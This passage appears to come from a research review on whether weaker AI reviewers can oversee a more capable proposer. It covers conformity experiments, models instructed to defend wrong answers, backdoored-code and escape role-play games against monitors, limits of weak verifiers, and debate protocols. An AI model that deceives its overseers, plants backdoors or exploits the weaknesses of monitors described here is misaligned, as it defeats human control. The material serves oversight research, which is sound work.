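Reception ranged from 15% to 83% over the nine combinations and had no significant relation to the peer's capability advantage, whereas it should rise with that advantage if weaker models simply deferred to stronger ones. When GPT-4.1 was wrong, it accepted 83% of the correct answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash offered, although Gemini was only 3.5 points better. Llama-1B accepted 18% from Gemma-2B, which was 23 points better. The 18% is based on only 56 cases, and such a small model may have been unable to follow a correct solution.

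The researchers also reversed the roles. They had Qwen-7B answer multi-step factual questions in a panel with two copies of Gemma-3-12B, which was 10.8 points better. When the Gemma models were wrong and Qwen was right, they adopted its answer 62.5% of the time. But they also abandoned correct answers after reading Qwen's mistakes, and their net gain was only 1.2 points.

It is unclear whether any of this is deference, because reception counts every change of answer, whatever the cause. The receivers read both the peer's reasoning and its answer, so they may have checked the argument, found it persuasive without checking it, or copied the answer. The researchers say that separating these possibilities would require showing some receivers only the answer and others only the reasoning.

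Whatever the cause, the panels ended up close to their most influential member. In the five settings that allowed a full comparison, the panel's best majority score never exceeded that peer's best score. Panels also dropped correct answers that a member already had 3.6 to 30 times as often as they found new ones. In the audit case, this would mean that B spots the missing deadline, reads A's case and drops the objection.

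### When the stronger model defends a wrong answer

To test how dangerous this influence could be, Nilayam and colleagues gave the peer both the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and told it to defend the wrong one. They kept everything else the same.

The Qwen-7B receivers finished 21.4 points above a panel of three Qwen-7Bs when GPT-OSS-120B was honest, and 6.2 points below it when GPT-OSS-120B was dishonest. Most of this 27.6-point difference came from losing the honest model's help, and the remaining 6.2 points were harm relative to having no strong member.

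This distinction matters to a government deciding whether to put A on the panel. Like the choice of voting rule, that decision also depends on how often A lies and about which decisions.

After one exchange, a Qwen-7B receiver that had started with the right answer ended with a wrong one in only 2.6% of cases when Gemma lied and 6.0% when GPT-OSS-120B did. Skill may not explain all of that difference, because Gemma kept to its dishonest role through all the rounds only 69% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B almost always did.

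Across the nine combinations, however, receivers gave up right answers more often when the lying peer had a larger advantage at the task (a correlation of 0.78). Llama-70B gave up 31% of its right answers to a lying GPT-OSS-120B, which was 36 points better. But Llama-8B gave up 25% of its right answers to a lying Qwen-7B that was only 4.8 points better.

So larger gaps did not make receivers accept more correct answers when they were wrong, but receivers did tend to abandon more of their own correct answers when the gap was larger. This gives some support to the fourth premise of the argument for parity, that a much more capable proposer can make bad proposals look good. The support is limited because the nine combinations share several models and tasks, and because the lies were about mathematics. A may find it easier to defend a false reading of a statute than a false sum.

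A lying model can also mislead models of equal skill. By the last round on the factual questions, a lying copy of Gemma had lowered the score of two other Gemmas by 9.5 points, compared with 4.5 points when the weaker Qwen-7B was the liar.

### What could reconcile the two studies

The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. Pappu and colleagues compare a team's performance with that of its best member, while Nilayam and colleagues compare weaker members' performance in a group with their performance alone. A panel can improve its weaker members' results without matching its best member. With an honest GPT-OSS-120B, for example, the Qwen-7B receivers rose to about 79%, but GPT-OSS-120B itself reached 80.6% in the same panel.

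This doesn't explain why the moon teams did so badly with their expert. A more likely reason is that members can compromise on a ranking. If one member puts the heater fourth and another puts it twelfth, they can settle on eighth. When two models answer an equation with 4 and 12, they gain nothing by settling on 8.

Mathematics is also easier to check. A receiver that could not find a solution may still be able to verify each step of one, whereas even a good argument about the heater leaves room for doubt. Pappu and colleagues draw on a similar idea from psychology, that groups solve problems well when a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right.

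A comparison between two ranking tasks fits this explanation. In some versions of these tasks, each member had part of the expert information. In the student election, where each model knew hidden facts about one candidate, telling the team who knew what reduced its excess error over a fully informed model from 66% to 17%. In the moon task, the same step reduced it only from 113% to 110%. The importance of a heater is a matter of judgment, which is harder to pass on than a fact about a candidate. The election figures are imprecise, though, with standard errors of 17 to 18 points.

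Naming the expert does not explain the difference well, because the mathematics receivers followed a peer that nobody had described as superior, while the moon teams failed to follow an expert that the prompt named. The source of the expertise may matter more. GPT-OSS-120B could reason better than Qwen-7B, but the moon expert was an ordinary team member with better notes and may have argued no more convincingly than the others.

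The number of rounds probably matters little. Both studies allowed four rounds, and with GPT-OSS-120B most of the gain had appeared after the first. Pappu and colleagues report that further rounds did not change their results much.

The audit instruction contains both kinds of question. B can read the text to check whether it sets a deadline. But whether the office's power to hold back reports outweighs the benefit to privacy is a matter of degree, and the panel may look for a middle position, such as the two-week deadline. That could be the best decision available. It could also reward A for starting with an extreme position, because that moves the middle closer to A's view.

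If A is dishonest, it may have both greater skill and the title of expert. These experiments did not test that version of the audit panel, which is the most worrying one. The liar in the sabotaged moon teams had no special standing or skill, and the liar in the mathematics panels was more skilful but nobody had named it as an expert.

### Weaker members in the majority

A is also outnumbered four to one, so its influence may depend on whether discussion can correct a mistaken majority. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Teams of models, most with three members, had to work out each character's type. They discussed the characters one at a time, and each model could revise its answer after hearing the others.

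When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models, began in a wrong majority, it ended with the right answer in 3.6% of cases, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Weaker models therefore seem least able to correct a shared mistake, even though their panels probably make more of them. However, the models had different teammates, and Flash-Lite's rate changed with its team, so these rates are not fully comparable.

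These figures suggest that A could be right about the audit instruction and still fail to persuade B, C, D and E if those four had already agreed on something else. The figures don't show that the weaker model had heard a correct argument, since the remaining teammate may also have been wrong.

Wu and colleagues also had a separate model rate the quality of arguments. In the largest puzzles they analysed this way, teammates reached the right answer 80% of the time after GPT-5 mini gave a good argument, and 93% of the time after the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did. The researchers take this as a sign that weaker models cannot judge strong reasoning well. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 mini's teammates may have been weaker, since they did not include GPT-5 mini itself.

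Discussion still helped these teams a great deal. On puzzles with four characters, it raised the share of correct team answers from 17% to 69%. Teams that tend to stay with a wrong majority can benefit greatly from discussion overall if their models often disagree at first or already agree on the right answer.

The benefit was much less reliable in Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from most to least skilled, and compared each group's vote before and after two rounds of discussion. With two Llamas and a Mistral, the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 51.8% to 43.6% after discussion. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one weaker model, it fell by about two points.

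Discussion improved accuracy in other groups. A group with one copy of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU, but this was still far below the 82.6% that its best member, GPT-4o-mini, scored alone.

Discussion improved four of the seven mixed groups on school mathematics, two on MMLU and none on common-sense questions. One common-sense question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the choices include "wearing out" and "falling apart". It is hard to imagine an argument that would settle which is right. This fits the explanation that models use a peer's correct answer when they can check it.

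Wynn and colleagues found that models changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else shared it. Telling models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not solve the problem, and sometimes they abandoned right answers more often.

Nilayam and colleagues recorded the strongest member's own answers, which show whether it became less accurate during discussion. A group's score alone can't show this, because the weaker members may account for a fall. When Gemma-2B discussed problems with two copies of Llama-1B, its accuracy fell from 61% to 49% over four rounds, on a small set of 100 problems. GPT-OSS-120B fell less in discussion with two copies of Llama-70B, from 80.4% to 77.3%. A more capable model can improve the others' accuracy and lose some of its own in the same discussion.

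### Majorities and job titles

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) studied the effect of how many peers give an answer, separately from the peers' skill or arguments. They asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, showed each model six made-up answers from colleagues, and asked it again. The colleagues' messages gave no reasons, and a typical one was "I go with (B)."

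In the baseline condition, three colleagues chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. Models that had first answered correctly then switched to a wrong answer 15.6% of the time. When all six colleagues chose the same wrong answer, the rate rose to 62.9%. Models that had first answered incorrectly switched to the right answer 32.7% of the time in the baseline condition and 51.5% when all six colleagues were right.

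Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Part of the difference may come from their baseline, which already gave the right answer three votes. Moving to six right votes adds only three, while moving to six wrong votes removes all three right votes and raises one wrong answer from one vote to six. They also note that questions a model first got wrong are probably harder, so a bare answer may not be enough to correct it.

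Following six colleagues can be reasonable, because under the jury theorem six independent and reasonably accurate voters can outweigh one. But a model shown only six matching answers cannot determine whether they are independent.

Unanimity also made existing errors more alike. When all six colleagues agreed on a wrong answer, models that had started with a wrong answer, whether or not it matched the group's, ended up choosing the group's answer 56.8% of the time. Someone who saw only the final votes would overestimate how much evidence they contained.

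The researchers then gave one colleague a title such as "team leader" or "research director", which had a much smaller effect than agreement among colleagues. The title raised the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6% in the baseline condition, and from 62.9% to 65.0% when all six colleagues were wrong.

In another test, the researchers gave titles to between one and five of the six colleagues. All the colleagues with titles chose one side, and all those without chose the other. Adding titles moved models towards the titled side by nearly 30 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. But each added title also added a vote for that side, so this test cannot separate respect for titles from ordinary conformity.

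When the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, asking the models to reason step by step reduced the harm from 63.9% to 36.5%, and asking them to reconsider after answering reduced it to 41.2%. Both changes also made the models less likely to accept corrections. They seem to have made the models more resistant to advice in general rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

A study of larger models found that the strength of authority made no significant difference. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulated groups of 20 agents discussing a policy that 16 of them privately opposed. The support behind the policy ranged from a weak signal among peers to an order from the top. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the opponents' public statements were supportive or neutral.

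That result is weaker evidence about deference than it sounds. The researcher assigned the private beliefs, told opponents that they wanted to fit in, and counted neutral statements as conformity. Conformity was also already so high that a stronger authority could have increased it only a little. When YS removed both the instruction to fit in and the suggestion that others supported the policy, conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%.

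More capable models did not conform less in these simulations. A single open objection usually did not raise public opposition much. After one speaker voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them, public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. The agents were discussing policies rather than questions with known answers, so some of their silence may have been tact. Tactful silence would do the same damage on the audit panel, because B, C and D could each doubt the instruction without anyone else knowing.

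### The pull of skill, numbers and reputation

Qwen2.5-7B took part in both the mathematics panels and the test with invented colleagues, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of how strongly each kind of influence affects it.

| Other participants | Qwen2.5-7B gives up a right answer | Qwen2.5-7B corrects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of itself | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| One stronger peer, lying or correct | 2.6% | 62% |
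| One much stronger peer, lying or correct | 6.0% | 60% |
| Six colleagues who disagree | 4.1% | 55.6% |
| Six who disagree, one with a title | 6.8% | 47.6% |
| Six who agree, all wrong or all correct | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Six who agree, one with a title | 96.8% | 99.2% |

In the first three rows, Qwen2.5-7B worked on mathematics and read full solutions. In the other rows, it answered multiple-choice questions and saw only the choices others had made, so it could do little more than count votes. The figures therefore don't fairly compare the influence of skill with the influence of a majority.

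Even so, this model rejected nearly all the false solutions when a single peer lied to it about mathematics, and it accepted most of the correct solutions it was missing. But it gave up almost every right answer when six colleagues opposed it without giving a reason. Adding a title to one of them changed little, partly because the model already gave way almost every time.

Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, gave up only 18.4% of its right answers when six peers were wrong, but it also accepted only 5.0% of corrections when six peers were right. A panel of such models would resist A's errors and reject almost all of its corrections. Whoever assembles a panel would need to test each reviewer for both resistance to errors and acceptance of corrections, because low conformity alone could mean that a reviewer never changes its mind.

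If B, C, D and E resemble Qwen2.5-7B, A's arguments may matter most at the beginning, when A has to persuade the first reviewers that a missing deadline is harmless and they can check the text. A later reviewer that sees their approvals but not their reasons may approve because they did, even if A's forty pages would not have convinced it.

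## How a weaker system can check a stronger one's work

For some tasks, a much weaker reviewer can judge a proposal's quality unaided, contrary to the second premise of the argument for parity. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trial division can require testing 24 primes, but if A offers 89 × 97, B can check it with one multiplication, and the result doesn't depend on A's skill, reputation or motives.

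In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called a proof kernel can therefore check a proof that none of its users could have found. But the kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so a valid proof may still prove something other than what was needed. Tests for computer code give a weaker guarantee. A weaker system can test a program it could never have written, but the tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include.

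*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good verifier. Its approvals must correspond to what is true, checking an answer must take far less work than producing one, and a system trained to fool the verifier must not be able to do so reliably. According to the paper, only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games currently meet all three. Human raters and language models acting as judges fail the third if a system trains against them for long enough.

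### Questioning a more powerful prover

A weak checker can do much more if it can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* with limited power that a claim is true. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

Suppose B cannot tell red from green, and A claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. B hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks A whether they have changed places. A can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

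The same idea works for calculations that are too long for the verifier. Let g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy, and suppose A claims that the four values of g add up to 10 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 9. B can catch the lie without adding up the four values:

1. B asks for a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true formula is 5x + 2, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9, which would expose A immediately. A therefore sends a false formula, such as 6x + 2, whose values add up to 10.
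2. B picks a random value for x, say 4. A's formula gives 26, so A must now defend the claim that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 26. The true sum is 22.
3. B asks for a formula for g(4, y). Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 must add up to 26, so A has to lie again, for instance with 4 + 18y.
4. B picks a random value for y, say 7. A's formula gives 130. B works out g(4, 7) itself, gets 102 and rejects the claim.

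This works because A's formula and the true one are different straight lines, which meet at most once. In step 2, A would have escaped detection only if B had happened to pick x = 0, where 6x + 2 and 5x + 2 are equal. A has to send its formula before it learns B's choice, so being more capable doesn't help it avoid detection.

B saves no work when g has two variables, but when it has 50, B needs only 50 rounds and one evaluation of g instead of adding up about 10¹⁵ values. If B picks from two billion numbers and no variable in g has a power above three, the chance that B accepts a false total is less than one in ten million.

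The verifier must work in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, such as the square or cube. If the steps instead doubled with each added symbol, a problem 100 symbols long would take about 10³⁰ steps. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, with no limit on time. Because the computer can reuse its memory, it can work through an enormous number of cases. One PSPACE problem is deciding who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

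In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim, while a false claim will probably fail whatever the prover does. Most computer scientists believe that many of these problems are too hard to solve in polynomial time, although nobody has proved this.

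So the second premise is false as a general rule, but the theorem is of little direct use to the audit panel. It covers only questions with an exact mathematical definition. The prover may need more computing power than any real system has, even to defend a true claim, so an honest A could fail to convince B. B must also follow the procedure exactly, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to a language model that reads an argument and forms an opinion of it.

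### Checking answers without a key

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how well language models check one another's work. Fifteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then checked solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers.

Stronger models' errors were harder to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors are unlikely to have simply come from harder problems.

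Qwen2.5-72B approved 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. Even if it approved every right one, its approval would multiply the odds of an error by 0.83, making it almost as uninformative as the lax reviewer's approval, which has a factor of 0.92. For the weaker Llama, the factor would be 0.32.

Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, whereas strong ones may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake. A's forty pages could fail the same way if A overlooked the missing deadline at the start and made no mistakes after that.

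More capable models were generally better at checking, but greater capability helped less on hard problems. In mathematics, their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was not much better than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B at filtering strong models' answers. Filtering raised the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points at most.

The checkers erred partly because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, 39% of their rejections of correct answers involved a mistake in their own solution. A checker that works this way loses the benefit of checking being easier than solving.

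A's explanation may not make its errors easier for B to find. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared seven models and found that the most accurate ones tended to give explanations that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because of the explanations for wrong answers. They also tracked one model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training. Its explanations let raters catch 72% of the school mathematics errors they had missed when they saw only the answer, but this fell to 60% after the model was trained on preferred responses.

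In the same study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw an explanation. With only about 150 judgments in each condition, this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

Changing the style of the explanations or adding statements of confidence did not help either. In mathematics, it did help to compare several solutions from the same model and rewrite the explanation to expose their inconsistencies. B could similarly ask A for several separate assessments of the audit instruction and look for disagreements among them.

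Questioning A might also help, if B knows enough to ask good questions. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model questions another about its answers, and the procedure marks some of them as trustworthy. On Humanity's Last Exam, when Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, the marked answers were right 27.9 percentage points more often than the rest. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the marked answers were right 7.1 points less often than the rest. Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. The verifier in an interactive proof avoids this problem because its questions are random numbers, which require no knowledge of the subject.

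Some AI judges approve answers that contain no argument. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

Small models look like much better judges when they are given the correct answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best, Phi-4, gave the right verdict 89.55% of the time. But each judge saw a reference answer beside the one under review, so the test largely measured whether it could compare the two. One of the two models whose answers were judged also solved 95% of one set of school mathematics problems, so a judge that accepted all its answers to that set would have scored 95% on them.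 Laddha and colleagues leave judging without a reference, which they call "a distinct, harder task", to future work. Phi-4 ranked ninth when the judges rated open-ended conversations instead.

Adding more reviewers may not make up for weak checks. As *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains, a reviewer's chance of approving a wrong answer varies from one error to another, and similar reviewers tend to miss the same ones. The earlier example, in which four reviewers together pass only 0.8% of harmful proposals, assumes that they judge independently. If instead all four miss the flaw in the same quarter of harmful proposals and each approves 6.7% of the rest, each still approves 30% overall, but about 25% of harmful proposals get past all four. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges amount to only about two independent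 votes.

The cascade paper also argues for measuring this with the proposer's own errors. B may catch a flaw that testers planted in A's assessment but still miss the mistakes that A actually makes.

### How many true labels a weak judge can save

Even measuring A's accuracy requires instructions with known answers (true labels), which take experts' time to produce. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that B cannot supply most of these labels if B is no more accurate than A.

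Suppose testers have B's marks for a huge number of A's answers, but true labels for only a few. They can use those few to estimate how far B's marks are off on average, then correct the overall score. At best, this is as precise as multiplying the number of true labels by

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between B's marks and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if B's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than A's answers. The factor is then at most 2, so B can save at most half of the true labels, however many answers it marks.

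To see why, suppose A gets 100 of 1,000 instructions wrong and B makes 100 mistakes in marking all 1,000. In the best case, B flags all of A's errors and its own mistakes are all false alarms, so half of its 200 flags are wrong. This gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8.

The audit panel would do far worse. If A is right 95% of the time, B is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent, ρ² is about 0.018. A test that needs 1,000 true labels without B's help would still need 982 with it.

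A weak judge can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose B grades A and F on yes-or-no questions, and both answer correctly whenever B does. On the questions B gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct, so the more accurate of the two gets the lower score.

The limit applies to estimates of average performance, not to the review of a single proposal. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If judging is much easier, B can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the second premise, but it shows how little B can help with testing if that premise is true.

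### Overseer and overseen as opponents

To estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap widens, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat it as a game. The overseer is the *Guard*, and the system trying to get past it is the *Houdini*. Each has an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess. If the ratings are G and H, then

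Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard's chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%.

Each of these ratings applies to one role in one game. Engels and colleagues measure general capability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses. They expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays as well as the game allows. A 400-point gap in general capability can therefore produce a larger or smaller gap in a game, depending on how steep each role's line is and which line starts higher.

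The researchers tested up to 14 models in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the two debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes the usual tests but fails on one chosen input, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company plots to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. Another model narrates the events and decides who wins.

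The last column of the table converts each success rate into the rating difference that would produce it in a single contest.

| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Guard's success at a general gap of 400 | Equivalent rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% | Guard 12 points ahead |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% | Guard 323 points behind |
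| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% | Guard 382 points behind |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, Houdinis hardly at all | 9.4% | Guard 394 points behind |

Debate has the highest success rate, partly because more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. But its 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other games. As the capability gap grows, success in Debate levels off near 50%.

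In Backdoor Code, Guards have the advantage when the two sides are equally capable, but Houdinis' ratings rise faster and overtake theirs. Stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but these were no subtler, since Guards detected them about as often as weaker models' working backdoors. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models' honest mistakes are harder to spot. One possible reason is that the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

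In Mafia and Wargames, the Guard's rating rises more steeply with capability than the Houdini's. This helps capable Guards but hurts one that is 400 points behind, because the steep slope also gives weak Guards very low ratings. They can't fall back on guessing at random, as a debate judge can.

All these percentages are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points. They also depend on the assumption that the Guard can bring in intermediate overseers whenever that improves its chances.

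### Oversight in small steps

In *nested oversight*, a trusted system checks one that is slightly more capable. If the second system passes, it oversees a third, and so on. On the audit panel, B might check a somewhat better system, which would then check A. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

For example, suppose both sides gain one game point for each point of general capability, and the Guard has a 600-point advantage when they are equally capable. A Houdini that is 1,000 points more capable than the Guard is 400 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 9% of the time. If the 1,000-point gap is split into five steps of 200 points, each Guard is 400 points ahead of the next system and wins 90.9% of the time. The chance that all five Guards succeed is 62%.

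The chain helps here because the Guard has the advantage in this game when both sides are equally capable. If neither side has an advantage at equal capability, extra steps lower the chance of success. In that case, a gap of 400 gives a 9.1% chance in one step and a 5.8% chance in two steps of 200.

Engels and colleagues calculated the results of these chains from single contests, without running the chains themselves. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but an intermediate system that wrongly passed its own check could deliberately clear the next system. The Houdinis also misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and planning an escape in a role-play is much easier than carrying one out. Oversight also has to keep working over time. By the researchers' formula, a monthly check that succeeds 99% of the time has an even chance of failing at least once within 69 months.

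### The panel's question has no answer key

Collective human control has no formal definition, so no proof can establish whether the audit instruction would weaken it. Without an answer key, people usually rely on expert opinion. *EuroExec* (2026), which had people assess language models' answers to open-ended problems that executives face, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different scores. Testing newer models would also mean repeating the study, because the original experts may no longer be available.

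Still, B can check much of A's case even if it could not have written the assessment.

| Part of the question | What B can check | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Whether it sets a deadline for clearance | How long a delay is too long |
| The law | Whether the statute A cites exists and contains the words A quotes | How a court would apply it |
| The path of a report | Whether the rules allow the office to hold it forever | Whether the office would do so |
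| Past practice | How many earlier reports exposed personal data | Whether better privacy is worth weaker scrutiny |
| A's assessment | Whether its claims contradict one another | Whether it omits something important |

An objection is often easier to check than a claim of harmlessness. C can show that the clearance rule is dangerous by describing one way a report could remain with the office forever, and B can check that description step by step. A would have to rule out every such possibility to show that the rule is harmless. If someone wrote the rules as a formal model, a program could search every path they allow, but it would miss cases where an official ignores the rules.

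A's greater skill may help it predict what the office will do, but it gives A no special authority to decide how much scrutiny people should give up for privacy. B can report that question as unresolved instead of adopting A's answer.

Testers could build a partial answer key from historical instructions whose consequences are known, such as old rules that let a ministry withhold reports. But the models' training data may include those cases. B might then reject an old rule because its training data described the scandal that followed, and still approve a new rule with the same flaw.

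## Arguing before a weaker judge

B can look for a deadline when told to, but it may never think to look. Debate gives the job of finding A's mistake to a second capable system, which wins by showing the mistake to B. The two debaters need to be roughly equal in ability, because each has to find the other's errors. B can be much weaker than both, as long as it can judge the last small claim on which they disagree.

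### How one small claim can settle a long dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a game in which two systems take turns making short statements and a judge then picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can confirm for any given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing about where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any of the earlier statements might have felt sure and been wrong. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. If both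 always choose their strongest reply, that line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

A mathematical case shows how little the judge may have to do. Suppose A claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. F, the sixth system that is as accurate as A, argues against it before B:

1. A has to split its total, and claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. F says the second count is false.
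2. A splits that count into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. F disputes the two.
3. A claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. F disputes the second claim.
4. A has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime, and chooses 15. B divides 15 by 3 and rejects A's original claim.

A can choose which count to falsify, but at least one must be false, because two true counts would never add up to a false total. For a range of 10¹⁵ numbers, the debate would take about 50 rounds, and B would still test only one number.

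Irving and colleagues show that, with enough rounds and perfect play by both sides, debate can solve any PSPACE problem with a polynomial-time judge. Interactive proofs can solve the same problems with one prover, but the verifier has to ask random questions. In a debate, the judge doesn't need to ask questions because the opponent finds the weak point in the argument.

Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy, and their only experiment was small. Two systems took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. They stress that debate works only if the revealed evidence can't be a lie. B, for example, would need to see the real audit instruction, not just the sentences that A and F claim to quote from it.

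### Mistakes that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, F could always identify the false half because it could count the primes itself. The method fails if F can tell that A's conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Barnes and Christiano with identifying this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020.

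Suppose A argues in 100 steps that no audit report can stay with the office for longer than a month. The conclusion fails if any step is false. F has good reason to doubt it, because another ministry buried several reports under an identical rule. But F can't tell which step is wrong, and checking one properly takes a week, so it has time to check only one before B decides. If F picks a step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the mistake and a 99% chance of challenging a sound step and losing the argument in front of B.

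B can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest argument might also need 100 steps. Either way, B would see a long argument and an opponent who can't fault it. A doesn't need to know where its own mistake is either, so this can happen between exact equals.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer one reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They design debates in which the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the problem is, so people might settle a dispute about a whole contract by reading a few sentences of it. The honest side can win even against an opponent with far more computing power, but only if it can work through the problem in steps that people can judge. F could do that for A's argument in about two years, which is too late if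 B decides next week.

Their second reply, *prover-estimator debate* (2025), no longer requires F to find the false step. A breaks its claim into steps, and F estimates the probability that each one is true. If F gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. To contest this, A must pick a step and argue that F's estimate for it is wrong, and the debate moves to that step. Even if A proves the step beyond doubt, the argument's chance of being sound rises by less than half a percentage point.

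F can now win with about as much computation as A uses. The guarantee requires that small errors in the estimates don't change the answer, and a legal argument that depends on one rare exception might not meet that condition.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies procedures in which a single prover convinces the verifier without a second debater, even when the computation has to consult an outside source such as human judgement. Like other interactive proofs, these procedures apply to exactly specified computations. If they also worked for the panel's question, A wouldn't need an equal to argue against it.

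### Why the debaters must be rough equals

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A beginner who can't evaluate a move can still count the score at the end, so a game between two strong players gives the beginner good evidence about who had the better position. But if a professional takes the worse position against another beginner, the professional will probably win anyway. The beginner watching will learn who plays better but nothing about the position.

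The same would happen if C argued against A. C might miss the best objection, or raise it and have no answer to A's reply. B would then see A win whether or not the instruction was harmless.

If F comes from another developer, it is also a better opponent than a second copy of A, which would share A's blind spots. Debate therefore still requires parity, but only between two systems. A government with one outstanding system and four mediocre ones can't hold a fair debate between different models, however good its judge is.

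### Judges who hear one side or both

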